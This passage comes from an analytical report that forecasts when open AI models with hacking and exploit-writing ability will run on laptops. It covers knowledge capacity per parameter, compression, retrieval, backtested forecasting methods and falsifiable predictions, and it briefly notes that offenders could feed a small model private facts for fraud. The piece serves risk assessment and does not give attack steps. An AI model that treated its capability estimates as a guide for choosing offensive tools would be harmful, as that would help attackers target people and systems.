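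Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out skills and those that handle language. Better methods can shrink the last two groups, which frees some room for facts, but each fact still takes up the same space.

### How much a parameter can hold

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on made-up biographies. They chose each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random, so they could calculate exactly how many bits the facts contained. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

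*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation by training models on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The amount memorised stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision stored no additional information.

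Both figures can vary between models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar random-data test on another family of small models, which stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

With 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the capacity is:

gigabytes of facts = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 23 billion parameters, slightly too many for the 16 GB class, could hold at most about 6 to 10 GB of facts. GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, could hold at most about 80 to 144 GB. Real models hold less because they also use parameters for language and skills.

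Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 GB. A model with 7 billion parameters could in principle hold that much.

### Li's 1,400 questions

Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. The easiest tier asks for the capital of Norway, and the hardest asks which country contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada). Many of the harder questions name a little-known computer scientist and ask for their field and one piece of their work. After removing 89 flawed questions, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

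score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(billions of parameters)

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points to the score. The line explains 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). The table uses this line to estimate scores for each memory class and lists one model that Li tested from each. Li ran many of the models through hosting services, so a compressed version run on a laptop could score lower.

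| Memory class | Total parameters at 4.5 bits | Score predicted by the line | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 7 billion | 38% | Mistral 7B, 37.6% |
| 16 GB | 21 billion | 45% | gpt-oss-20b, 43.5% |
| 32 GB | 45 billion | 50% | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, 54.8% |
| 128 GB | 180 billion | 60% | gpt-oss-120b, 56.4% |
| 256 GB | 360 billion | 65% | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 74.8% |

To find out whether newer models store facts more efficiently, Li added release dates for 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026. At a fixed size, the factual knowledge score (from 0 to 1) rose by 0.0013 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge followed the densing law, the score would have risen by 0.0129 a month, or about 15 percentage points a year.

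The same is true of the 8-billion-parameter class. Llama 3 8B scored 43.8%, and Qwen3.5 9B, which is about two years newer, scored 44.1%. Over much the same period, the best models of this size roughly doubled their scores on the GPQA science questions.

A flat trend doesn't rule out slow progress. At the upper end of Li's 95% range, 0.0033 a month, the size needed for a given score would still fall by almost half each year. That is much slower than a tenfold fall, but it would matter over several years.

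The trend also describes the average model, while a hazard forecast depends on the best one. Among models that fit in 32 GB, Gemma 2 27B scored 42.8% in mid-2024 and Qwen3.5 35B-A3B scored 54.8% in early 2026. Most of that gain disappears if the comparison includes Mixtral 8x7B, a December 2023 model that scored 53.3% and, at 47 billion parameters, is just too large for the class. The best small models may therefore know somewhat more than they used to, but these scores show no gain comparable to those in reasoning.

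### Why total parameters matter more than active ones

A mixture-of-experts model can store a fact in an expert it rarely uses and still retrieve that fact when a question requires it. The model's factual knowledge can therefore be spread across all of its parameters, not just those active for any one token.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this directly with 32 experts per layer. Their models used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token, yet ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge per total parameter. Among Li's 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained 41%. Part of that difference arises because the active counts fall in a narrow range. Benjamin and Lawrence point out in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the typical error in predicting a model's size was only about 13% larger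 with active parameters than with total parameters.

The two gpt-oss models are a clearer example. They activate similar numbers of parameters, 3.6 and 5.1 billion, but they scored like ordinary models with 16 and 106 billion.

For abilities that depend on knowledge, researchers should therefore define size classes by memory or total parameters. Classes based on active parameters or speed would group the two gpt-oss models together and hide most of the difference in their factual knowledge. Running a model partly from disk also matters more for these abilities, because a user who accepts slower output can then run a model that stores far more facts than one that fits in memory.

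### Is the result built into the questions?

The relation between size and score is partly a result of how Li chose the questions and models. He sorted the questions with six reference models of increasing size and dropped the roughly 15% that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, which guarantees some relation. He also left out models that refused too often or seemed damaged by later training, which improves the fit. Li removed questions whose answers a model could work out, so the result doesn't cover knowledge that depends partly on inference.

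The flat time trend is harder to explain this way. The larger reference models are also mostly newer, so the filter can't have removed questions because a new small model beat an old large one. Benjamin and Lawrence also reran the analysis of Li's first version with controls for developer and model family, and without the open reference models. The trend stayed close to zero every time. The result was similar on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Li didn't write. At a fixed size, SimpleQA scores rose by 0.03 percentage points a month, compared with about 2 points on GPQA, although only ten models had usable SimpleQA scores.

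The test is much less reliable for judging a single model. When Li estimates a model's size from its score, the 90% range runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but scores like a model with 1.5 trillion. The test counts refusals as ignorance, so models that often refuse look smaller than they are. Three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 differ widely, and none should be taken as its real size. Li's first version put it at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence got about 1.5 trillion after correcting the scoring and removing 131 doubtful questions, and Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion.

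A bigger problem is that small models seem to store far less than they could. Mistral 7B has room for Wikipedia by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, but it scored only 7% on the tier of questions that includes when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, so the storage limit can't be the main reason. Most likely, the model saw such facts too few times during training. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge when useless facts filled seven eighths of the training text. Adding a label to the useful text reduced the loss to about twofold.

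Models may also have trouble recalling facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that the strongest models store rare facts almost as often as popular ones but have more trouble retrieving them. If the same is true of small models, better training could help them recall facts they already store.

So Li's trend probably reflects which facts developers have tried to teach small models more than it reflects a hard limit. Developers have little reason to train a laptop model on the founding dates of small towns. The storage limit means a small model can't know everything, but it could still know a single dangerous subject well.

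### Does heavy compression erase rare facts first?

The evidence on how compression affects factual knowledge is mixed, and most of it comes from small models. Allen-Zhu and Li found that compression to 8 bits did not reduce a model's capacity for facts, while compression to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. At that rate, the 23-billion-parameter model would hold only 2 GB of facts. But they used an early compression method on models filled to capacity, and ordinary models probably have more unused capacity. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) tested real models with 7 to 14 billion parameters at 4 and 8 bits and found that factual recall declined only modestly, though somewhat more in the smaller models.

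In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested compression down to about 2.6 bits. They asked 27 compressed models to define 429 rare English words and use each one in a sentence. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost 20 to 67% of the definitions they had got right before compression, and they lost more rare words than common ones. They often kept using words they could no longer define. One model that had correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe" after compression. Most models above 3 billion parameters kept nearly all their definitions, and the usual 4-bit format did no clear damage to any model with at least 1 billion.

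A rare word is still far more common than most of Li's facts, so this is only indirect evidence. Singh and colleagues also cite a study by Wu and colleagues that found the opposite pattern in models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, where compression harmed answers about popular people and things more than answers about obscure ones.

At 4 bits, the loss of facts is probably small for any model worth tracking. Nobody seems to have measured the loss for a large model compressed to about 2 bits, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash on a 128 GB laptop. Running Li's questions on the compressed model would measure it and would take little compute.

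### Documents in place of stored knowledge

The main reply to Li's argument is that a model running on a laptop can use facts stored outside the model. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or roughly 27 GB of plain text, which fits easily on an ordinary drive. Software can search the documents and paste relevant passages into the prompt, a method called retrieval. Searching the web reaches far more material, but it leaves a record with the search company, which the user can avoid by searching a library already downloaded to the laptop.

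Researchers disagree about whether small models can use the text they retrieve. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters by giving them passages that were certain to contain the answer. Models below 7 billion parameters still failed 85 to 100% of the time on questions they couldn't answer alone. When models could already answer a question correctly, adding passages made them get it wrong 42 to 100% of the time.

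Newer models do much better. *LMMR* (2026) tested eight models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters on 7,405 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. With retrieval, Qwen3.5 4B gave exactly the right answer 57% of the time. The paper did not test the models without retrieval, but a model this small probably could not have produced most of those correct answers without it. Training seems to matter at least as much as size, since two models with 3 billion parameters scored 54% and 21%.

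The most relevant experiment for specialist science is in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), which used 250 questions on inertial confinement fusion. Retrieval raised a Gemma 4 model's score from 34.7 to about 49, mainly by reducing serious errors, but the model still trailed the best ones. The much stronger GPT-5.4 gained little from retrieval. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that small models with good retrieval came close to larger ones on questions that call for cited sources. The system did worse on biomedical questions, where its document collection was a poor match.

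Retrieval makes up for some of the knowledge a small model lacks, and will probably make up for more as small models get better at reading. It works best when the user has a document containing the answer and asks a question that leads the software to the right passage. A beginner who doesn't know what to ask gets less from it.

### Which dangerous abilities need rare facts?

No study appears to have tested this directly, so what follows is inference from results that researchers collected for other reasons.

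Hacking seems to depend mostly on skill. GLM-5.3 is much better than GLM-5.2 at writing browser exploits but has the same base model, so the improvement is very unlikely to have come from more factual knowledge. Attackers also usually have the target's code or can probe the target, which gives them many of the facts they need. Remembering code still helps, as Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 showed, but anyone can download the code of open-source programs.

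Written biology questions seem to fall in between. Gemma 4 31B scored 47% on Li's test, over 20 points below a Kimi model with a trillion parameters. On SecureBio's three tests, it trailed the newer Kimi K3 by only 4.5 to 8.3 points. The scales differ, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest SecureBio's tests depend less on obscure facts than Li's does. Textbooks and papers repeat much of virology many times, so a small model can learn it more easily. The details of a particular procedure may be much rarer, and some of what a laboratory worker needs isn't written down anywhere, so neither a bigger model nor a document library would supply it.

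Fraud or harassment aimed at a private individual probably depends most on rare facts, such as the person's employer, relatives and habits. Few models of any size store these facts about ordinary people, but an offender can look them up and give them to a small model, which then only has to write a convincing message.

If these inferences are right, the need for a large model offers less protection than Li's argument first suggests. It would be a mistake to assume either that the required size falls tenfold a year for an ability that depends on many obscure facts, or that an ability is out of a laptop's reach because the model alone fails a knowledge test. Testers can check whether missing facts explain a small model's failure by giving small and large models the same hazard test with and without a local document library. If the library closes most of the gap, the small model lacked facts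 that a user can already supply.

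## Forecasting when a capability will fit on a laptop

Once a model has a dangerous ability, there are three ways to estimate when a given machine will be able to run a model with the same ability.

The lag method takes the date when the ability first appeared in any model and adds the usual delay for that class of machine:

arrival date = date of first appearance + lag

It assumes that small models will pick up this ability about as quickly as they picked up earlier ones.

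The required-size method starts from the smallest open model that already has the ability:

months to wait = log₂(current size ÷ size that fits) × months per doubling of density

Each doubling of capability density halves the size a model needs, so the logarithm gives the number of halvings still needed. The method assumes that the model size needed for the ability in question falls at the measured rate, and that some developer will train and release a model of the right size.

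The class-score method extends the class-score curve until it reaches the threshold:

months to wait = (threshold score − best score in the class now) ÷ points gained per month

It assumes that the class keeps gaining points at the same pace, which means little unless the test stays the same.

### GLM-5.3 Flash on a 16 GB laptop

GLM-5.3 Flash is a useful starting point because it is the smaller sibling of a model with proven hacking ability. Z.ai released it on 26 August 2026 with 320 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). At 4.5 bits per parameter, the model takes up 180 GB. A 16 GB laptop with 13 GB free has room for about 23 billion parameters. To fit, the model would have to shrink 14-fold, which takes 3.8 doublings of density.

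That takes 13 months at one doubling every 3.5 months, the rate in the densing law, and 30 months at one doubling every 8 months. The slower rate is a cautious choice, close to the pace of Alibaba's models, which roughly halved in size between generations seven months apart. The table repeats the calculation for the other memory classes, using the reserves recommended earlier. For the 16 GB class, the recommended reserve would leave 12 GB instead of 13 GB and make the dates two to four weeks later.

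| Memory class | Parameters that fit | Doublings needed | Arrival at 3.5 months each | Arrival at 8 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 GB | 180 billion | 0.8 | November 2026 | March 2027 |
| 32 GB | 45 billion | 2.8 | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| 16 GB | 23 billion | 3.8 | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 8 GB | 7 billion | 5.5 | April 2028 | April 2030 |

The fast date for the 128 GB class has already passed, so anyone with the hardware could check that forecast now by running GLM-5.3 Flash and the best open models under 180 billion parameters on the same hacking tests. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

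These dates only estimate when a smaller model might match GLM-5.3 Flash, and it isn't clear how good Flash is at hacking. The published exploit results are for the full GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters according to *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). If the forecast starts from the full model, reaching a 16 GB laptop takes five doublings instead of 3.8, which moves the dates to February 2028 and about the end of 2029. One test of Flash on ExploitBench would show which starting point is right and remove four to ten months of uncertainty for very little money.

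Developers also don't release models at every size. Many of the strongest small models have 27 to 36 billion parameters, too many for a 16 GB laptop at 4.5 bits per parameter. If the next suitable model has 15 billion, like the MiniCPM5 model that Artificial Analysis described in December 2026, the ability has to fit into a smaller model, which adds two to five months to the wait.

### Claude Mythos Preview on a gaming card

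Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Adding Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on a gaming card gives a date between October 2026 and April 2027. That is at least a year earlier than most of the dates for a 16 GB laptop, and part of the range has already passed.

Some of the difference between the forecasts comes from the hardware. The newer gaming card in Epoch's study holds a model of about 40 billion parameters, and shrinking that to the 23 billion that fit on a 16 GB laptop takes another 0.8 doublings. That adds three to six months, so the lag method forecasts a Mythos-level model on the laptop between about January and October 2027. The end of that range now meets the start of the required-size forecast from GLM-5.3 Flash.

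Anthropic hasn't published the size of Mythos Preview, but Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* guesses 8 trillion parameters for its cost estimate, and *Claude Mythos 3 Capabilities and Additions* assumes 10 trillion. Shrinking 8 trillion parameters to 40 billion takes 7.6 doublings. At 3.5 months each, that would take about 27 months, which is hard to reconcile with 6 to 12 months.

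Older data show the same conflict. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI never confirmed. The June 2023 version scored 31% on the GPQA science questions and 1,275 on LM Arena, which rates models by user votes. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 36% and 1,286. If the GPT-4 figure is right, the model size needed to match its scores fell 67-fold in 12 months, a drop that would have taken 21 months at the densing law's rate.

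The most likely explanation is that the first model to show an ability is usually much bigger than it needs to be. A developer trying to be first has little reason to make the model compact, and later developers can reproduce the result with better data and a teacher model to train from. GLM-5.3 supports this explanation, since it came close to Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits less than five months later with perhaps a tenth of the parameters. The required-size method therefore has to start from the smallest model known to have the ability, not the first.

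The lag method has its own weakness, because Epoch measured the lag on general exams and user votes. Developers work hard to raise small models' exam scores but may not put the same effort into browser exploits. The early end of the range already looks doubtful, because in October GLM-5.3 scored 32 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, while the best-known small models score about 20. No small model has a public ExploitBench score, though, so the forecast hasn't strictly failed yet.

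The range of 6 to 12 months is also too narrow for a single ability, because it spans the average lags on four tests, and individual models vary more than averages do. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which covered individual cases and open models of any size, was 5 to 22 months.

### Extending a class-score curve

The class-score method requires a rate of gain on one unchanged test, and version 5 of the Intelligence Index has existed only since late October. Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index at the same time to provide a continuous scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an estimate based on item response theory, the statistical method CAISI used to combine hacking tests.

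For example, we can estimate when a model that runs on a 32 GB machine will match the general ability of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Raschka reports that Fable 5 scored at least 323 on the Progress Index, and that the best closed model's score was 368 on 3 December. The leading models therefore gained at most 45 points in 177 days. The best small models score 300. If they improve at the same rate, they will need at least another three months to reach 323, so they would match Fable 5 in March 2027 at the earliest.

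Borrowing the leaders' rate is a big assumption, but the small class has no public history on this index to use instead. The required-size method gives a much later answer. Raschka lists Amazon Ergo, released on 1 December with 1.1 trillion parameters, at 323 points. Reducing the required size to 45 billion parameters takes 4.6 halvings, so a model of that size would match Ergo between April 2028 and early 2030. But a 35-billion-parameter model is already only 23 points behind Ergo, which suggests Ergo is another model much larger than its ability requires. The class-score estimate is probably closer for general ability, but it would be a poor guide to hacking, where nobody knows the small models' scores.

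A forecast depends as much on the shape of the curve as on its slope. Hugging Face's article on the 128 GB MacBook Pro forecast 75 points for May 2027, but extrapolating from its doubling time gives a score above 75 by mid-December 2026 and an impossible 102 by May 2027.

A straight line through the article's first and last scores, 10 in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026, gives 66 in May 2027. Treating the scores as percentages and extending a straight line through their log-odds, so that growth slows as the score nears 100, gives 71. So the article's projection is close to a sensible estimate despite the error.

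We can test the curves on the article's own data. By October 2025, the score had risen from 10 to 33 in 17 months. Extrapolating from those two scores alone to May 2026 gives 42 with a straight line, 48 with the log-odds curve and 54 with constant doubling. The actual score was 47, closest to the log-odds forecast. One success doesn't prove that log-odds is always the right choice, but there is a good reason to use it, since a percentage can't keep doubling.

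Nobody will be able to check the 2027 projection properly on the new index. Globaia, which charts AI progress, dropped the Intelligence Index in November because version 5 had rescored only the newest models, and switched to Epoch AI's capabilities index. The new index has no maximum score, unlike the old one, but its units are still arbitrary. Epoch AI warns that the slope means nothing by itself and that only a change in slope shows progress speeding up or slowing down.

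### The gap that was due to close on 3 December

In mid-2026, Dborin measured how far the best open model trailed the closed ones on the Intelligence Index (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026). The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December 2026.

Open models had not caught up by the predicted date. Raschka checked on 3 December and found the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on the Progress Index. Amazon Ergo, released two days earlier, was 177 days behind. This is not quite the same series Dborin used, because the Intelligence Index had changed in the meantime. The change made the prediction look less accurate, since Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that moving from version 4.3 to version 5 widened the gap between the best open and closed models from 3 points to 12.

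Dborin never put much trust in the line. He repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks and found that open models' average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. In coding, the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other tests it had grown somewhat. The average was closer to the actual lag than the headline forecast was, but still overestimated it by almost two months.

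A straight line also fits the lag badly, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then drops. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later, though the model hadn't changed. Measured only on release days, the lag shows no clear trend toward zero. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

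Cloutier and colleagues better describe what happens over several years. A leading laboratory makes an advance and jumps ahead, the others work out how to copy it, and the gap closes until the next advance. A line fitted while the gap is closing will nearly always reach zero if extended. The forecaster also has to allow for the next jump, and the old data contain only two or three such jumps.

### Did an open model match Mythos Preview in 2026?

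Citizen Hacker, a website that tracks when freely available models will match Mythos Preview, forecast that they would do so in 2026. Its thresholds were Mythos Preview's scores of 94.5% on GPQA Diamond, 77.8% on the programming test SWE-bench Pro, and 83.1% on the hacking test CyberGym.

The forecast came true in August if judged by the CyberGym mark, which GLM-5.3 met with a score of 84.5%. But *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* notes that the model trailed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on other hacking tests. It also fell slightly short of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and probably further short on long attacks. The forecast therefore seems nearly right about exploit-writing, but it has not been shown to be right about hacking as a whole.

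There was an early sign that CyberGym was a poor benchmark for forecasting parity. Citizen Hacker reported that GLM-5.1 had already beaten Claude Opus 4.6 on it, by 68.7% to 66.6%, and concluded that unmonitored models were ahead of publicly available monitored ones. But when British and American government testers examined GLM-5.1's successor on a wider range of tasks, they found it only about level with Opus 4.6. If a test overstates the ability of open models, they will reach parity on it before they reach parity more broadly.

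The site's other measure counts the days from when a leading model first reaches a given score on SWE-bench Verified, another programming test, to when an open model does. This gap fell from 440 days to 106 in about two years. GLM-5.3 arrived a little over four months after Mythos Preview, so 106 days was a decent guide to when a large open model would follow. The measure doesn't predict when a capability will fit on a laptop, because the count stops at the first model with downloadable weights, whatever its size. The site calls such models "locally runnable", but few people own a machine that can run GLM-5.3 well.

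The projections to the three marks use five or six models each. The site prefers this method partly because the line fits the points well. But a good fit is easy to get with so few points when each one is a new record, so it is very weak evidence about next year.

### Published forecasts for private machines

Pateder's *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* gives the most careful published forecast for ordinary laptops. It gives a date for each combination of ability and memory size, on machines that now cost about $1,000 to $5,000. Pateder expects a model at the level of Claude Fable 5 to fit in 16 GB by early 2029. These dates are for equal benchmark scores. He adds 6 to 12 months for equal performance in real use, which would put a laptop model as useful as Fable 5 between mid-2029 and early 2030.

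The required-size method gives a similar answer. Getting from Amazon Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters down to 23 billion takes 5.6 doublings, which would be complete in July 2028 at the fast rate or August 2030 at the slow one. Pateder's date falls inside that range and implies a doubling time of just under five months. If Ergo is larger than it needs to be, as the small models' scores suggest, his date is probably too late for general ability.

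Pateder calls his dates conservative because they leave out any improvement in laptops. Bedor, in *Is the Future of AI Local?*, calculates that a basic MacBook Pro could run a 15-billion-parameter model in 2020 and a 34-billion-parameter model in 2025, when it had twice the memory. At that rate of about one doubling in five years, better hardware would bring an early-2029 date forward by only two to four months. Because memory is so expensive now, the date may not move at all.

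solresol, a pseudonymous blogger, chains several lags together instead. An ability moves from leading closed models to open ones in 4 to 8 months, from there to gaming cards in another 10 to 20, and to ordinary office computers a year later. On this schedule, a gaming card runs a Mythos-level model in 2028 or 2029, and office computers run something equal to Fable 5 in late 2029.

One step in this forecast came eight months to a year early. solresol expected open models capable of serious hacking between April and August 2027, but GLM-5.3 was already writing browser exploits in August 2026. The error came from assuming that general-purpose models wouldn't match Mythos Preview until the end of 2026, although GPT-5.5 had made a comparable jump in April. Counting from Mythos Preview's actual date, the same lags put that capability on a gaming card between June 2027 and August 2028. solresol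 admits to a terrible forecasting record and a habit of being too cautious, and this error fits that habit.

solresol's estimate for gaming cards is mostly judgement. It puts them 14 to 28 months behind the leaders, more than twice the lag Epoch measured. But solresol considers reliability as well as test scores, and thinks small models become reliable later. This is a reasonable objection to Epoch's figure, even if solresol's own number is a guess.

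jhammant, in *The LLM Time Machine*, predicts that by April 2027 the best model on a 128 GB MacBook Pro will score over 90% on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The page already credits Qwen3.6 27B with 86% and 88%, so this is a forecast of a few points. For April 2028, it expects local models to be about equal to closed ones "on every standard benchmark". That could easily come true without telling anyone much, since all good models end up with similar scores on old tests. On one newer set of scientific tasks, Artificial Analysis found in October that the best open model with released weights scored 13%, compared with 63% for the best closed one.

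### Lambert's hardware argument

Nathan Lambert was more reassuring in April, in the Interconnects essay where he guessed Mythos's size. He estimated that running a model with 8 trillion parameters takes around 100 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips and costs about $10,000 a day. Far fewer people can get that many chips than can download the model. He concluded that such models would strengthen the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

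The estimate is plausible. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 100 of them can hold 8 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, with no memory left over. Lambert stresses that both the size and the price are guesses, and his argument would hold even if they were off by several times. Even a 2-trillion-parameter model needs more than a terabyte of memory at 4.5 bits per parameter.

However, this argument applies to a model as big as Mythos, and smaller models may gain the same ability. GLM-5.3 needs about 424 GB of memory at 4.5 bits per weight, while GLM-5.3 Flash fits on a $9,500 desktop. If Flash kept most of the larger model's skill, the cost of the necessary hardware fell within five months from $10,000 a day to a single $9,500 purchase. Nobody has shown that Flash kept that skill, which is another reason to test it.

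Lambert partly predicted this. He expected open models to fall behind in general ability but thought they might keep up in coding, because public code provides plenty of training material. He called the amount of specialist knowledge behind Mythos a major uncertainty. He also welcomed a delay of 6 to 18 months before open developers reproduce a closed model's abilities. The delay for exploit-writing turned out to be shorter. His point still holds for people with ordinary laptops in December 2026, and the forecasts above are largely about how long that will last.

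### Testing a method on the past

A backtest applies a forecasting method to only the data available at a past date, then compares the forecast with what happened. This is fairly easy for open models because their sizes, release dates and scores stay public.

A forecaster using the lag method in December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had just scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, would have expected a small open model to match it between May and October 2025. In Epoch AI's data, with the size limit fixed at 40 billion parameters, small open models had taken 10 months to match both GPT-4 and its November 2023 update, 7 months to match Claude 3 Opus, 6 for GPT-4o and 5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% in July 2025, one point short of o1 but within the forecast period.

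Past lags are a less reliable guide in other data. Bedor lists how long open models of any size took to match six leading closed models, and the times range from 4 to 16 months. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, open models had matched only three of the six, after 9, 16 and 4 months. A forecast based on their average of almost 10 months would have been far too long, because DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview in only 4. Bedor writes that open models matched everything except GPT-4 within six months, but his table gives nine months for ChatGPT and seven for GPT-4o.

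A backtest of the required-size method shows how much the starting model matters. In September 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B scored 71% on the MMLU-Pro exam, according to jhammant. Going from 72 billion parameters to the 23 billion that fit on a 16 GB laptop takes 1.65 doublings, so the method forecasts a laptop-sized model with the same score between March and October 2025. Microsoft's 15-billion-parameter Phi-4 matched the score in December 2024, before that range began.

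But Qwen2.5 32B, released on the same day as the larger Qwen2.5 model, had scored 70%. Starting from that release, the method predicts a date between November 2024 and January 2025, and Phi-4 came out in the middle of that range. However, Phi-4 did much worse in LM Arena's votes than on exams. It scored 1,258, below the older Gemma 2 27B, so it may have been a little less capable in practice than its exam score suggested.

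Two mistakes can make a backtest look better than it should. The first is counting only the models that open developers have already matched. OpenAI's o3 scored 83% on GPQA in April 2025, and no small model in Epoch's table had reached that by August. Leaving o3 out makes the lag look shorter, so the forecaster should include it as "at least four months". The second is trying many methods and reporting only the one that worked, because with so few past cases, at least one method is likely to fit by chance.

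### From a single date to a range

A forecast that gives only a single date doesn't show how much that date depends on choices that reasonable people make differently, such as which models to include and what success rate to require. For example, *Reevaluating AI 2027 Timelines Takeoff Alignment and China* discusses how fast the length of tasks that AI models can complete is growing. The estimated doubling time was 135 days when the data included Claude Opus 4.6 and models had to succeed half the time. It was 155 to 175 days without that model, or when models had to succeed 80% of the time.

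Trends also include jumps. On the same page, the task length doubles in 47 days, from 90 minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 to 186 for Mythos Preview in April. Forecasters get a date that is too late if they fit a smooth curve to the earlier models, and too early if they fit one to the jump.

A simple way to build a range is to give each uncertain input a low and a high value and run the calculation for every combination. For GLM-5.3's hacking ability on a 16 GB laptop, the starting size is 320 or 753 billion parameters and the doubling time is 3.5 to 8 months. The earliest result is October 2027 and the latest is about the end of 2029. A middle doubling time of 5.3 months gives April 2028 for the smaller starting size and November 2028 for the larger. The middle dates deserve more weight because each extreme requires errors in both inputs that push the date the same way.

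The outcome could still fall outside this range, because a new training method could beat the fast rate or a wave of restrictions on open releases could stop the series. So it makes sense to leave perhaps a 10% chance on each side.

### A doubling time for the skill itself

The doubling times of 3.5 and 8 months both come from general abilities. For hacking, researchers could measure the rate directly from two open models that reach the same score at different dates:

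doubling time = months between them ÷ log₂(larger size ÷ smaller size)

The best available pair of models is GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes Flash's mixture-of-experts design as a scaled-down version of GLM-5.2's and lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters. If Flash at least matches GLM-5.2's 24% on ExploitBench, the model size required for that score fell 2.3-fold between June and late August, halving about every two months. A lower score would mean the required size fell more slowly. Either result would be more useful for this forecast than another general benchmark.

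A usable rate needs several pairs of models, many runs of each model, and starting models that were the smallest of their time to reach the score. In Lebovic's test on ten unpublished flaws, a 35-billion-parameter model beat a previous-generation model more than eleven times its size. Taken literally, that is about 3.5 doublings in a single generation, but it comes from one pair, and each model had only one run per flaw.

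None of these rates applies to abilities that depend on obscure facts. Li's data on factual knowledge are consistent with the required size halving at most about once a year. At that rate, the 3.8 doublings would take about four years. Biology probably needs two forecasts, one for the model alone and one for the model with a library of documents.

Until someone measures the rate for hacking, the range has to include both general rates. One reason to lean towards the faster rate is that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's exploit score without getting larger, which shows that developers are still finding large gains in training. But nobody has shown that a small model can stay on track through an attack lasting many hours, and exams don't test that.

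### Saying in advance what would prove it wrong

"Mythos-level AI on laptops by 2028" can't fail, because its author can always argue about what Mythos-level means. A forecast that can fail names the machine, the test, the score and the date. For example:

"There is a 90% chance that, by the end of 2029, a computer with 16 GB of memory will run an open-weight model that scores at least 50% on ExploitBench, at 5 tokens per second or more, from a file averaging at least 4 bits per parameter. The chance of this happening before October 2027 is 10%."

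The 50% threshold is slightly below GLM-5.3's score of 54.4%. The forecast should also specify the tools and the number of attempts allowed. Because the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench will probably end up in training data, testers should prepare a second set of newer flaws and run GLM-5.3 on both sets, so that they can set an equivalent threshold for the new one.

Larger memory classes allow the laptop forecast to be checked before 2029, because the forecast applies the same rate to them and the capability should reach them first. If no open model under 180 billion parameters matches GLM-5.3 Flash at writing exploits by the spring of 2027, even the slow rate was too fast and the laptop dates should be later. If a model that fits on a 32 GB machine matches it before June 2027, the fast rate was too slow and the dates should be earlier.

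Both checks require someone to run the tests. At present, a laptop model could pass the mark without anyone knowing. A forecaster who wants to be held to a predicted date therefore has to test the leading models in each size class every few months and publish both passes and failures.

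## Acting on the results: rules, releases and defence

Forecasts don't help with harms that are already here, such as disinformation, phishing, and faked voices and images. These need far less computing than a long hacking attack. Puri worked out how much computing it would take to repeat four kinds of real campaign with open models of up to 30 billion parameters.

### Campaigns that fit on one chip

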